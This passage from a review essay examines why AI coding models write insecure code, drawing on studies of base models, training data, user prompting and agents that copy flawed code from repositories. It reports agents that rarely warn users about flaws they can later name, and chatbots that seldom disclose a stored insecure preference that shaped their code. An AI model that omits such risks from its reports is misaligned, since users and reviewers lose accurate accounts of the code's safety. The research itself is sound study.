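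Melo and colleagues report that models favour insecure code in about 92% of cases. They count a pair as misaligned if the vulnerable version does better on any one of the three measures, even if the patched version does better on the other two. If a model had no preference and each measure were an independent coin toss, at least one would favour the vulnerable version 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The real measures are partly related, which changes that baseline somewhat, but 92% is much less striking when a model with no preference could score nearly as high.

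The separate measures give a very different picture:

| Measure | Share of pairs in which the patched version does better, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 73% to 76% |
| Uncertainty | 72% to 76% |
| Total log-probability | 15% to 16% |
| All three | 8% to 9% |

In about 60% of pairs, the patched version scores better on perplexity and uncertainty and worse only on total log-probability. Without total log-probability, the share of misaligned pairs would fall from 92% to about 31%.

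Adding tokens to code lowers its total log-probability unless they make the surrounding code easier to predict, because each token multiplies the probability of the passage by a number below one. Security patches often add code, such as an input check. In these pairs, the patched code was 71 to 136 tokens longer on average, depending on how the model divided code into tokens.

Suppose the NumPy patch had added 71 tokens, for a total of 258, and the patched version had a perplexity of 4.5, making it clearly easier to predict per token than the vulnerable version. Its total log-probability would be −258 × ln 4.5, or about −388, so the vulnerable version would still score much higher, at −300. The patched version would need a perplexity of about 3.2 to match that score. Adding 71 tokens of comments could lower the total by a similar amount, even though comments have no effect on security.

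Melo and colleagues deliberately left this measure unadjusted for length. They say adjusting it would practically turn it back into perplexity, and they wanted to capture the disadvantage that longer, safer code faces. Models may leave out checks because code without them is a common way to continue. But the total for one exact patch understates the chance of a safe answer, because it counts only one way of writing the check. There are usually many, with different variable names and error messages, but only one way to leave the check out.

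The paper also argues that under greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next token, a model will write the version with the higher total. This doesn't follow, because the model picks one token at a time and never compares the totals of two complete passages.

They checked whether length explained their result. For CodeLlama-7B, they compared the number of tokens a patch added with whether the patched version had the higher probability, and found almost no correlation (r = −0.078). They also found no significant effect in a regression (p = 0.595), and results for the other models were similar. This is good evidence against a steady trend in which the patched version has the higher probability less often as patches get longer.

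The weak correlation between added length and losing doesn't rule out length as the cause of most of the losses. If adding 20 tokens is usually enough to make the patched version lose, patches that add 20, 70 or 200 tokens would all tend to lose, and the correlation could be close to zero. Comparing only pairs of equal length, like the two NumPy versions, would be a better test. The two statistics also fit together poorly, because a correlation of −0.078 across roughly 2,500 pairs would normally be statistically significant, though tiny. In their discussion of limitations, the authors acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to patch length and might confuse length with preference.

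The perplexity results don't show that base models favour secure code three times out of four, either. Added lines often repeat names from earlier in the passage, so they are easy to predict and lower the average perplexity. The patches also date from August 2022 or earlier, so the corrected files may have been in the models' training data.

Base models prefer some vulnerable code. The vulnerable version did better on all three measures in about 14% of pairs, and the NumPy example shows this preference can exist when both versions are the same length. These results support part of the learned-habits explanation, but they don't show how often a base model would write vulnerable code.

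### Changing the training data

To test whether insecure training data causes insecure output, researchers would need to train two models in the same way on data that differs only in how much insecure code it contains, then give both the same plain requests. Doing this from the start of pretraining would be expensive for a capable model, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest experiments change the data used in fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples after a model has learned to write code.

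People can design training data that makes a model write less secure code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes research in which a few specially written files steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions. Cotroneo and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of fewer than 700 functions and found that a higher share of vulnerable examples led to more vulnerable output. But these experiments simulate sabotage, and ordinary public code might have a much weaker effect.

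Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran the most informative test with ordinary code. They used the static analysis tool Semgrep to scan 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a public code collection. About 5% had at least one quality problem, more often something like a missing time limit on a web request than a security flaw. Roughly a fifth of the flagged functions, or about 1% of all those scanned, had a security problem.

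The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small code model, on the full collection. They fine-tuned another copy on the collection after removing the flagged functions and code with Python syntax errors. Both models then wrote the same 551,641 functions from descriptions, and Semgrep scanned the results. The security figures below are the total number of problems multiplied by the share that Semgrep classed as security problems.

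| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the full collection | Fine-tuned on the cleaned collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with any quality problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Security problems found | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| Tasks solved on HumanEval, a coding test | 39% | 51% | 50% |

The model trained on the cleaned collection produced about 45% fewer security problems than the one trained on the full collection, with no significant loss on the coding test. Both models started from the same place and the collections were 94% identical, so the difference is hard to explain unless the flawed examples had an effect. Those examples made up only a small share of the data, which supports the idea that a model learns from what programmers do in similar situations rather than from the average across all code.

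Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to check the output, so the second model may have learned to avoid patterns that Semgrep recognises without becoming equally good at avoiding other flaws. The researchers also didn't try to attack the generated code. Removing the flagged functions removed thousands with no security problem, so the training sets differed in more than insecure code. Both models had already been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens that nobody had cleaned for this experiment. The remaining 2,760 security problems might come from that pretraining, from flaws that Semgrep missed in the fine-tuning data, or from mistakes the model makes on its own.

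Some mistakes can be common in a model's code even though they are rare in the human code it trained on. The model trained on the full collection, for example, often left out the brackets needed to call a function and wrote "if" statements whose two branches did the same thing. These mistakes aren't security flaws, but they show that researchers can't infer what the training data contains just from the mistakes a model makes.

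A second experiment points in the same direction but adds very little evidence. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) trained two copies of CodeT5, a small pretrained code model, one on 113,811 Python functions and the other on the same set without the 6% that Bandit, a static analysis tool, had flagged. Each model then attempted five security-related tasks. On three of them, neither model wrote code that worked well enough for its security to be judged. On a fourth, both wrote safe code.

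The two models differed only on the fifth task, looking up a user in a database. The model trained on all the data pasted the username into the database command, while the model trained on cleaned data used placeholders, as in a parameterised query, though its code needed repairs before it could run. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak. One difference in five tasks could easily be chance, and repeating each task three times didn't help because each model gave the same answer every time.

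### Why SQL injection improved

The simplest version of the learned-habits explanation, that models reproduce whatever flaws are in public code, does not fully account for how current models handle SQL injection. This flaw was among the five most common security weaknesses in the functions that Improta and colleagues scanned, yet newer models have become better at avoiding it. Veracode found no similar progress on cross-site scripting or log injection.

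Evidence from base models doesn't explain the difference. Melo and colleagues write that models prefer secure code more reliably in injection classes such as SQL injection. But for CodeLlama-13B, they list SQL injection among the five classes with the weakest preference for secure code. The patched version had the higher total log-probability in only 14% of the SQL injection pairs, even though, of the five classes, SQL injection had the largest perplexity advantage for patched code. Length could be distorting this comparison too.

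One possible explanation is that models also learn the safe habit from public code. A parameterised query is short and looks similar across projects, so a model can learn the pattern just as it can learn the unsafe one. That would fit Veracode's explanation that the other two flaws are harder to recognise from a single line. Better training after the base-model stage could also have produced the improvement, and none of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

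## How much comes from what users leave unsaid?

A request for a sign-up form could be for a class demo that a student will delete the same evening, or for a page that will store real people's passwords for years. If the user doesn't specify which, a model that saves passwords as plain text has still delivered everything the user asked for, and in the demo this does no harm. The model may be able to write the safer program but have had no indication that anyone wanted it.

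In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Pedro Farinha distinguishes capability failures, where a model can't build a protection, from specification failures, where it could have built the protection but didn't infer that the task required it. Benchmarks usually mix the two, because they leave security requirements out of the request and then score the answer against them. Farinha argues that some of what people call insecure code results from nobody telling the model what the code had to withstand.

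But users' silence about security can't by itself explain the pattern of flaws. In Veracode's tests, where no request mentioned security, models usually avoided SQL injection but rarely avoided log injection. When users don't mention security, the result depends on the model's default, which differs from one flaw to the next. It is also hard to argue that models mistake requests for demos in LSCBench, where agents fill gaps in real software projects. A weaker version of the explanation is consistent with both findings. It holds that models can write some protections that they leave out when a request doesn't mention security. Researchers can estimate how many by mentioning security and counting what changes, as they had already done in experiments with people.

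### Programmers given the same task

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a working day to finish the registration page of a university social network. They told ten that the study was about storing passwords securely. They told the other ten that it was about how easy Java frameworks are to use, and left security out of the task. Half of each group worked with Spring, which has a ready-made tool for hashing passwords.

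None of the ten students whose task didn't mention security stored the passwords securely, including the five who had Spring's tool available. Of the ten who were told about the security requirement, seven at least hashed the passwords. Four of those seven wrote programs that reached 6 on the researchers' scale of 0 to 7, where 6 meant current industry practice.

The students with the plain task often knew how to make it secure. In interviews afterwards, all five who used Spring showed a good understanding of hashing. Eight of the ten said the task hadn't required security or they hadn't realised it did. (One student who was given the security instruction still saved plain text, explaining, "I'm lazy.") Several also said they would have done it properly for a real company.

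Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested that excuse by posing as a start-up. They hired 43 freelance developers to write the registration code for a photo-sharing site, and asked about half of them to store passwords securely. Excluding one freelancer who suspected a study, 13 of the 21 who were asked hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not. Being paid by what seemed to be a real client had made little difference to the developers' habit of leaving out security unless asked for it.

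When a freelancer's first submission stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked in the chat for secure storage. Of the 18 freelancers who received this message, 12 then hashed the passwords. One called the job "a piece of cake" and finished it in ten minutes, but used an outdated hash. Another wanted an extra €20. Many of the freelancers thought the client should ask for security in the job description, including some whose own description had mentioned it.

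The instruction also exposed a lack of knowledge. Five of the 13 freelancers who hashed passwords when asked used MD5, which computers can calculate far too quickly for it to protect a password. Five others who had the instruction used base64 or reversible encryption, and some freelancers who chose such methods were confident that the methods were safe. So for people, much of the problem was that nobody had asked for security, but some didn't know how to provide it even when asked.

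A model could behave the same way for different reasons. The freelancers had a budget and other clients, and extra work took time. A model has no such reason to save effort, but it may have learned from code that people wrote under those conditions. If programmers hash passwords mainly when a client insists, public code will include programs that don't hash them, and a model could pick up the habit without judging what its own user wants. In that case, the unstated-intent explanation would describe how the flaw got into human code, and the learned-habits explanation would describe how the model acquired it.

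### When the programmer has an AI assistant

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 80 freelancers the university registration task in the first half of 2024. One group of 20 had no extra instruction. The researchers told the second group to use an AI tool, the third to store passwords securely, and the fourth to do both. Most participants who used AI chose ChatGPT. The next table shows the freelancers' first submissions. The plain-text counts come from the paper's list of individual results.

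| Instruction | Mean security score, out of 7 | Submissions with plain-text passwords |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 17 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 3 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 of 20 |

The gap between 1.3 and 0.3 wasn't statistically significant, so these results don't show that AI tools made the code worse. The security instruction made a large difference with or without the instruction to use AI.

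Some freelancers ignored the instruction to use AI, and the contrast is sharper among those who followed it. Of the 15 who used an AI tool and were not given the security instruction, 12 submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. None of the 13 who used an AI tool and were given the security instruction did so, although four of them used a hash too weak for passwords. These smaller groups may differ in other ways, because the freelancers chose whether to follow the AI instruction. But both groups used the same tools, which could help with hashing once the developer had a reason to ask about it.

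Yardim and colleagues also recorded the screens of 21 students doing the task in 2023. One student, who had no security instruction, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. Its suggestions included bcrypt, a hashing scheme made for passwords. The student used every suggestion except bcrypt. ChatGPT had offered a secure option unprompted, but it had no effect because the student treated security as outside the task.

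Another student did ask about hashing, and ChatGPT recommended bcrypt with a salt. When the student couldn't install bcrypt, they asked how to hash a password without adding libraries. ChatGPT replied with a fast general-purpose hash and no salt. It had recommended a salt earlier in the session, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the omission. The researchers suspect that it left out the salt because the new question mentioned only hashing. This is a clear example of a model answering the literal request, but it is a single conversation with a tool that is now several generations old.

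### The prompting gap

Professional engineers who use newer tools also leave security out of their requests. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and AI, then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose to add a profile-update feature, start a new project or fix a file-upload bug, and none of the task descriptions mentioned security.

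None of the 14 engineers put a security requirement in their first prompt, even though they had just spent part of an hour discussing security, which should have made them more careful than usual. (One passage in the paper gives 12 of 14, but the rest consistently gives none.) Even engineers who had named specific types of vulnerability in the interview left them out. Bappy and colleagues call this the prompting gap. They think the tools' design encourages it, because a prompt box leads people to describe what the program should do and leave security problems to be caught in review.

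Most engineers didn't catch it in review either. Only two found a problem that the task description hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the new profile feature took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The other waited until the assistant had finished and asked whether any security concerns remained. The engineer hadn't considered attacks that overload a server, but the assistant had been able to deal with them all along and did so after this one short question.

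This was a small study, and the engineers knew that nobody would use the code. One was satisfied with the result but said it wouldn't have satisfied him in his actual job. He may be right, but the students in 2017 said much the same, and the freelancers who believed they had a real client did only slightly better.

An agent could ask when it can't tell what a user wants, but it rarely does, according to Baumann and colleagues. In their recorded sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, so they explained much of what they wanted only after the agent had acted.

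The 3% figure covers every kind of turn, so it isn't a failure rate. Only 12% of prompts asked for new code, and many of the others asked the agent to explain existing code or save changes, which seldom calls for a question. Nobody counted how often a request left a security question open. An agent also doesn't need to ask before hashing a password. It can hash the password and tell the user, which takes less of the user's time than a question would. The figure does show that agents usually settle an ambiguous request by choosing for the user, so their defaults matter.

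### What one extra sentence changes

If models wrote most insecure code because users hadn't asked for security, asking for it should fix most of the problem. It didn't with the older chatbots, whose file servers were mostly still vulnerable when the request asked for a secure one. Newer models respond better. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to all 450 LSCBench tasks asking for code that was functional, secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities, then reran four models. The secure pass rate rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Sol and two Chinese models, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the exception. Functional pass rates barely changed.

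Without the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working but insecure code for about 64% of the tasks (89% that worked, minus 25% that were also secure). A gain of 15 to 21 points would remove roughly a quarter to a third of that insecure code. This is a large effect for one sentence with no technical information, but most of the insecure code would remain.

The reminder helped much more with some weaknesses than others. The three models that improved reached a secure pass rate of about 50% on unsafe loading of uploaded data, file paths and memory safety. Their rates stayed low on exposing private information and on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues conclude that models still lack knowledge of secure coding even after a reminder. The models may also fail to protect private information because a request for secure code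 doesn't tell them whether, for example, one customer may see another's order history. That rule may be known only to the people who run the project.

Other tests of general reminders have had mixed results. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes work by Kharma and colleagues, who tested five models in four programming languages and found that security prompts changed the types of weakness without significantly reducing the total number of vulnerabilities. On *BaxBench*, the general reminder helped models that reason before answering but not the others. This could be because reasoning models can work out what "secure" means for the task before they write any code, but the comparison doesn't test this.

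*BaxBench* calls its third prompt, which names every weakness the tests check, unrealistic and uses it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve. In the published results, this prompt raised the secure pass rate of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, from 56.1% to 68.6%. With it, 81% of the programs worked, and about 85% of those were secure. Of all programs, 19% didn't work and about 12% worked but could still be exploited.

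### Giving the agent the requirements

Few users could list a program's weaknesses before it exists, but an organisation can write down its security requirements once and let a coding agent look them up. Farinha tested this with a security manual converted into a searchable collection. A server compared the text of each task with the collection and returned the requirements that seemed to apply, such as validating outside input or keeping details out of error messages. It returned no sample code. The collection was finished before Farinha used the benchmarks, so nobody could have fitted it to the benchmarks' tests.

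The DualGauge benchmark consists of short Python tasks and uses a language model to judge the security tests. With the requirements, the share of 59 tasks whose code passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. Agents running Claude Opus 4.7 passed 30 of 34 path traversal tests, up from 16. They also passed all 19 cross-site scripting tests, up from 14, and all nine log injection tests, up from none.

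On the log injection tasks, the same model went from failing every test to passing every test once it was given a list of requirements. Veracode attributed low log injection scores to models struggling to work out where a piece of text came from, but this result looks much more like a protection the model left out than one it couldn't write. However, there were only nine tests, the tasks were short, and the judge was sometimes too lenient, passing every security test in two tasks for code that hadn't run.

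The other benchmark was *BaxBench*. The next table combines Farinha's three runs of 28 scenarios, one with Claude Opus 4.5 and two with agents running Opus 4.7.

| Added to the request | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 61% | 70% |
| Applicable requirements | 69% | 58% | 84% |
| Names of the tested weaknesses | 80% | 69% | 87% |

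The requirements brought the share of working programs that were secure close to the level reached by naming the weaknesses, without relying on knowledge of what the tests would check. They didn't produce more programs that were both working and secure, because the stricter code failed more functional tests. The results also varied widely between runs, and the samples were small. In one run, naming the weaknesses produced 15 secure working programs, while saying nothing produced 18.

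Farinha created the manual and the server, so he has an interest in the result, and no outside expert has reviewed the requirements. He published the programs and records from the experiment, so others can at least check his explanation of each failure.

### Intent or information?

When a reminder turns an insecure answer into a secure one, the model must have been able to write the protection but hadn't applied it. Any single change could be luck, since a model's answers vary between attempts, but luck doesn't explain a gain of 15 points or more across 450 tasks.

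The reason the reminder worked is less clear. In one *BaxBench* scenario, certain text can make a search pattern take extremely long to process. Opus 4.5 left the program open to this weakness when it had no reminder, and again when it was given 41 security requirements, none of which covered slow search patterns. When the prompt named the weakness, the program passed the test. The model could evidently write the protection, but it had learned from the prompt both that the user cared about security and what the danger was. Identifying the danger is a large part of writing secure code.

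The more a prompt explains about how to write secure code, the less its effect shows about whether the model was only missing the user's intent. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that prompts about specific weaknesses consistently do better than general security instructions. The largest improvement it cites, a 94.5% reduction, came from a prompt that combined guidance on preventing the particular weakness, a set of universal rules, and safeguards for the programming language. Success with this much help shows that a model can follow good instructions, but not that it would have known what to do if the user had said only that the program was for real customers.

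A general security reminder reveals much less, so it is the better test of unstated intent. But it can underestimate what a model can do, because a model that fails with one reminder might succeed with another. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that are identical except for an added section on security. It treats the effect of that section as a lower bound, because a better-written one might achieve more. *SecureForge* (2026) provides evidence for this. Prompts that its researchers optimised automatically reduced weaknesses more than a general security prompt did, even when that prompt included information about the specific weakness.

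Unstated intent accounts for a substantial part of the problem, but how much depends on the tasks and on how much the prompt reveals about the weaknesses to avoid. A one-sentence general security reminder in the prompt removed perhaps a quarter to a third of GPT-5.6-Sol's working but insecure code on LSCBench. On *BaxBench*, naming the weaknesses cut the insecure share of working code from 30% to 13%. Neither figure applies directly to an agent working in a repository already full of insecure code, where the existing examples counteract a reminder.

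None of these experiments isolates the effect of not knowing whether the code is for a classroom demo or a real sign-up page. To do that, researchers would have to tell the model who will use the program and what data it will hold, without mentioning security. The manual in Farinha's study makes this distinction with three levels of risk, based on how exposed an application is, how sensitive its data are and how much harm a failure could do. The level determines which requirements apply. The benchmarks don't provide that information, so Farinha set every task to the middle level.

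## Why do agents write flaws that they can recognise?

The existing files that a coding agent reads before writing code sometimes contain flaws. Sun and colleagues tested whether such flaws spread into the agent's new code. When they then asked agents to look for bugs, the agents could usually name the flaws they had written, but they had almost never mentioned them before being asked.

### The same task with different neighbours

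Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in whether related code was secure. If an agent's results differ between two such repositories by more than chance would explain, the security of the related code must be the cause.

In the first experiment, agents wrote the server side of a small web application in a repository that already contained up to five finished applications. These were unrelated to the new one, and an agent could have ignored them. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each finished application, and both versions passed the functional tests. They combined 24 applications with four frameworks to make 96 tasks, and also ran every task with no finished applications in the repository. Exploit tests then attacked the new application, covering seven classes of weakness across all the tasks, including SQL injection and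 path traversal.

The second experiment used five real C and C++ projects from CyberGym, a collection of known memory-safety flaws in open-source software. Each flaw comes with the developers' fix and an input that makes the flawed program crash. The researchers removed the code that the fix had changed and asked agents to write the missing code from a short description that didn't mention the flaw. They chose 20 flaws for which the project contained similar code elsewhere. In one copy of the repository the similar code had the necessary safety check, and in the other it didn't.

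The agent's code passed if it built with the rest of the project and did not fail on the input that triggers the crash. This is a weak test of whether the code works, because code that meets both conditions can still do the wrong thing. The secure pass rates in this experiment may therefore be too high, but the same test applied to both copies.

One task came from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. GPT-5.6 Sol had to write code that adds two bytes to a file path stored in a fixed amount of space. A file for another type of card already contained almost the same code. In the secure repository, that code first checked whether there was room, and the agent copied all of it, including the wording of the error message. In the insecure repository, the check was missing. The agent copied the code without adding a check, and the test input crashed the program.

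### How much the neighbours mattered

The next table shows how the secure pass rate changed in the web tasks, compared with having no neighbours. Sun and colleagues state some of these figures, and the others are calculated from their averages.

| Agent's model | With insecure neighbours | With secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 points | +1.4 points | 5.9 points |
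| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 points | +2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 points | +9.0 points | 12.5 points |
| Average | −3.4 points | +4.4 points | 7.8 points |

Each agent wrote 288 programs per condition, so 3.4 points is about ten programs. A difference that small could be chance for any one agent, but all three did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones. When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, five neighbours also had a larger effect than one.

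In C and C++, all five agents had lower secure pass rates when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. The drops ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4, and chance can't explain them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest, from 91% to 42%. These tasks depend on the rest of the project, so the researchers couldn't run them without any related code. The gap therefore combines the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones, and this experiment doesn't show how large each effect is.

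Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger here because agents have to read the surrounding code to do the task. The choice of tasks probably matters too, because each had a close match elsewhere in the project. An automatic search found similar code for only 253 of 804 flaws, and the researchers then discarded more than half of those they reviewed by hand. The 35-point gap is best read as applying when a relevant example exists, and most flaws may not have one.

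The agents may also have seen these public projects during training. GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original in half of its runs, but failed because it had no network access. If some agents did remember the fixed version, remembering it didn't cancel the effect of an insecure example in front of them.

### A flaw spreads when it fits the task

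An agent could treat insecure code nearby as a sign that nobody on the project cares much about security. This would be a version of the unstated-intent explanation, with the hint coming from the repository instead of the user. If so, the agent would become more careless in general, and badly stored passwords in nearby code would also lead it to write more path traversal flaws.

Sun and colleagues tested this with neighbours whose flaws belonged to weakness classes that didn't apply to the new application. The secure pass rate changed only slightly and in no consistent direction, even with a prompt to follow the existing style. When the researchers gave the neighbours flaws from a single class, agents mostly introduced more flaws of that class. The increases were largest for poorly protected passwords and other credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting. So the agents seem to copy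 particular patterns, with little sign that they lower their standards in general.

This also helps to explain an earlier study that seems to contradict the experiment. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and code security by a different team from the one behind LSCBench, included its own experiment. The researchers showed six models either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 C and C++ functions, then asked for a new function in the same programming style. After vulnerable examples, 48.7% of the new functions had the flaw in question, compared with 45.4% after patched ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant for any model, and Wu and colleagues concluded that models are resilient to insecure examples.

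Their main prompt, however, asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different domain. An unsafe way of reading a video file may have no counterpart in a function that sorts names, so this test is closer to the condition in which neighbours also had little effect on agents. The measurement was also less reliable, because a language model judged whether each function contained the flaw and nobody ran an exploit test. The judge reported the flaw in 45% of functions written after *patched* examples, even though those functions were meant to do something unrelated. This suggests that it may have raised many false alarms, which would hide a modest difference.

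The study is still useful despite these objections. Wu and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for a similar function, or told the model to use exactly the same techniques, and report consistent results. All six comparisons showed more flaws after vulnerable examples, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The experiment is decent evidence that a single insecure example doesn't make everything a model writes next insecure. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that finds almost the code it needs in a nearby file.

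### Asking agents to be consistent or careful

Many teams want new code to look like their existing code. Sun and colleagues added an instruction to explore the repository and follow its structure and style. In the web tasks, the instruction strengthened the effect of both secure and insecure neighbouring code. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In C and C++, the gap between results with secure and insecure neighbouring code widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points.

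Another instruction told agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. In C and C++, this narrowed the gap for every agent but didn't close it. In the web tasks, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it had reached without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbours also helped less under this instruction than under the one to follow the existing style. The agents apparently relied less on existing code altogether, without getting better at telling good examples from bad ones.

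A general security reminder, which also helped on standalone tasks, had a similar effect. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's secure pass rate in C and C++ from 91% to 100% in secure repositories and from 42% to 68% in insecure ones, where it removed nearly half of the failures. With either the warning or the reminder, all five agents still scored 11 to 32 points lower in insecure repositories than in secure ones.

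A lack of skill does not easily explain GPT-5.6 Sol's results. It completed every attempt securely when it had a reminder and a good example, but failed 32 times in 100 when it had the same reminder and a bad example.

### Finding the flaw afterwards

Sun and colleagues next looked at code that agents had written in the insecure C and C++ repositories and that had crashed in the exploit test. They resumed each session from its end and asked the agent to review the code it had just written for bugs. In a separate copy of the session, without that question, they asked the agent why it had written the code that way.

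A review counted only if it identified the specific flaw, so a vague warning or a different bug didn't qualify. The researchers attributed a flaw to following existing code only if the agent said its choice matched code elsewhere in the project and that code did have a similar flaw. They also checked whether the agent had warned the user in the last message of each original session, before anyone had asked a question.

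| Agent's model | Named the flaw when asked to review | Said it had followed similar code | Had warned the user unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

The first two columns are based on a few dozen pieces of code per agent. The warning figures come from a larger set of sessions, which included the secure repositories. Claude Opus 5 warned users in 5.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

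*Broken by Default* found the same pattern in older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers, who run a security company, asked each of five models to review its own code for security. The code came from 89 programs in which a mathematical solver had proved there was a flaw, and the models identified 70 of them as vulnerable. This is weaker evidence than the reviews in the table, because the question already mentioned security vulnerabilities and the study doesn't report how often the models would have flagged safe code. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs, which could mean that it recognised the flaws or that it flagged nearly everything.

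When an agent is asked to review code, the code is finished, nothing else competes for the agent's attention, and the request suggests that there may be a flaw to find. While writing, an agent has to notice a danger before it can do anything about it. So the ability to name a flaw on request doesn't show that the agent was aware of it while writing the code. The researchers could read the reasoning of only one of the tested models, GLM 5.3, so the missing warnings are not evidence that agents knew about the flaws and didn't mention them.

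In *SoK*, another review of the field, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "knowledge-actuation gap" for the difference between what models know about security and how secure their code is. They wrote 6,382 questions based on published rules for secure coding and compared models' answers with the code the models wrote. The models scored well on the questions but much less well on the code. Models that knew more did write more secure code, so knowledge isn't irrelevant. But they also wrote more code that worked, so the questions may partly have measured overall ability.

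Patir and colleagues also point out that a model that has learned a rule may still not recognise when it applies, or may add a check that is incomplete or in the wrong place. *SecReason* (2026), which examined the reasoning that models wrote before they delivered code, provides evidence that thinking about security isn't enough. Even when the reasoning mentioned security, between 5.4% and 61.1% of the resulting code failed security tests.

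### Do the explanations give the real reason?

An agent's explanation that it followed existing code may describe what happened, or it may be a plausible account produced afterwards. Readers can't tell which from the text alone, because both would read the same.

The experiment's results support the agents' explanations as a group. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58 of 100 attempts when the surrounding code was insecure and 9 when it was secure. Secure examples would have prevented 49 of the 58 failures, about 84%, assuming they never made the agent do worse. That is close to the 75% to 79% of cases in which the other three agents cited existing code, though Sun and colleagues didn't ask GPT-5.6 Sol for explanations.

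The OpenSC sessions give more direct evidence for single cases. Before writing any code, GPT-5.6 Sol volunteered that a neighbouring file already had the logic it needed. In the secure repository, it said it was applying "that block verbatim". The code it then wrote matches the neighbouring code line by line, so the evidence doesn't rest only on what the agent said.

However, Sun and colleagues don't report what agents say about code they wrote when the surrounding code was secure, or about flaws that have no counterpart in the project. If agents cite the project's conventions whenever someone asks them to justify their code, we can learn little about any particular flaw from the 75% to 79% figures.

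Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, gave chatbots a reason to write insecure code and checked whether the chatbots mentioned it. Some chatbots store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. For each of 194 programming tasks, the researchers told a chatbot to remember that the user preferred a certain insecure method "for ease of debugging". They then gave it the task in a new session without repeating the preference. The vulnerability rate rose for all four chatbots in all five programming languages, by between 2.7 and 50.3 points.

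The users in this study had asked for the insecure method at some point, so the chatbots weren't being insecure entirely by default. But a developer who switches off a safety check while debugging probably doesn't want every later program to leave it out.

The researchers read ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to the Python tasks, which date from mid-2025, and found that ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in 10.3%. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 75% to 79% for coding agents, because nobody asked the chatbots to explain themselves and the preference may have had no effect on many of their answers.

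Even so, ChatGPT must have left out the cause most of the time. The stored preference raised the share of vulnerable answers from 53% to 64%, so it must have changed at least 11% of all answers. Even if every mention of the preference occurred in those answers, ChatGPT disclosed it in only about a fifth of them. For Gemini, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about two thirds, which is too high to show whether it usually left out the cause.

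The two models also mentioned the preference much more often when the researchers put the same words in the user's message instead of stored memory. They did so in 56% and 57% of answers, although the vulnerability rate rose by less. A mention also doesn't prove that the preference influenced the code. In one answer, ChatGPT noted the user's preference for an insecure way of comparing signatures and then used the secure way.

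Chen and colleagues also asked the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini to screen preferences before storage, using only ones that had led to vulnerable code. The models flagged all 57. The test included no harmless preferences, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such a filter would raise. As with the code reviews, the models recognised the risk when asked about it directly, but they often followed the same kind of preference when it came up in the middle of a programming task.

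The claim that coding agents copied existing code is credible mainly because an experiment that changed the existing code confirms it. Without such an experiment, an agent's own account would be weak evidence, and its failure to mention a cause would be even weaker evidence that the cause played no part.

### Do rewards for function explain it?

Copying explains where a flaw comes from, but not why an agent that can find the flaw finishes without looking for it. The fourth explanation, rewards for function alone, is a possible answer. If training rewards an agent only for passing functional tests, the reward doesn't teach it to do anything more once they pass.

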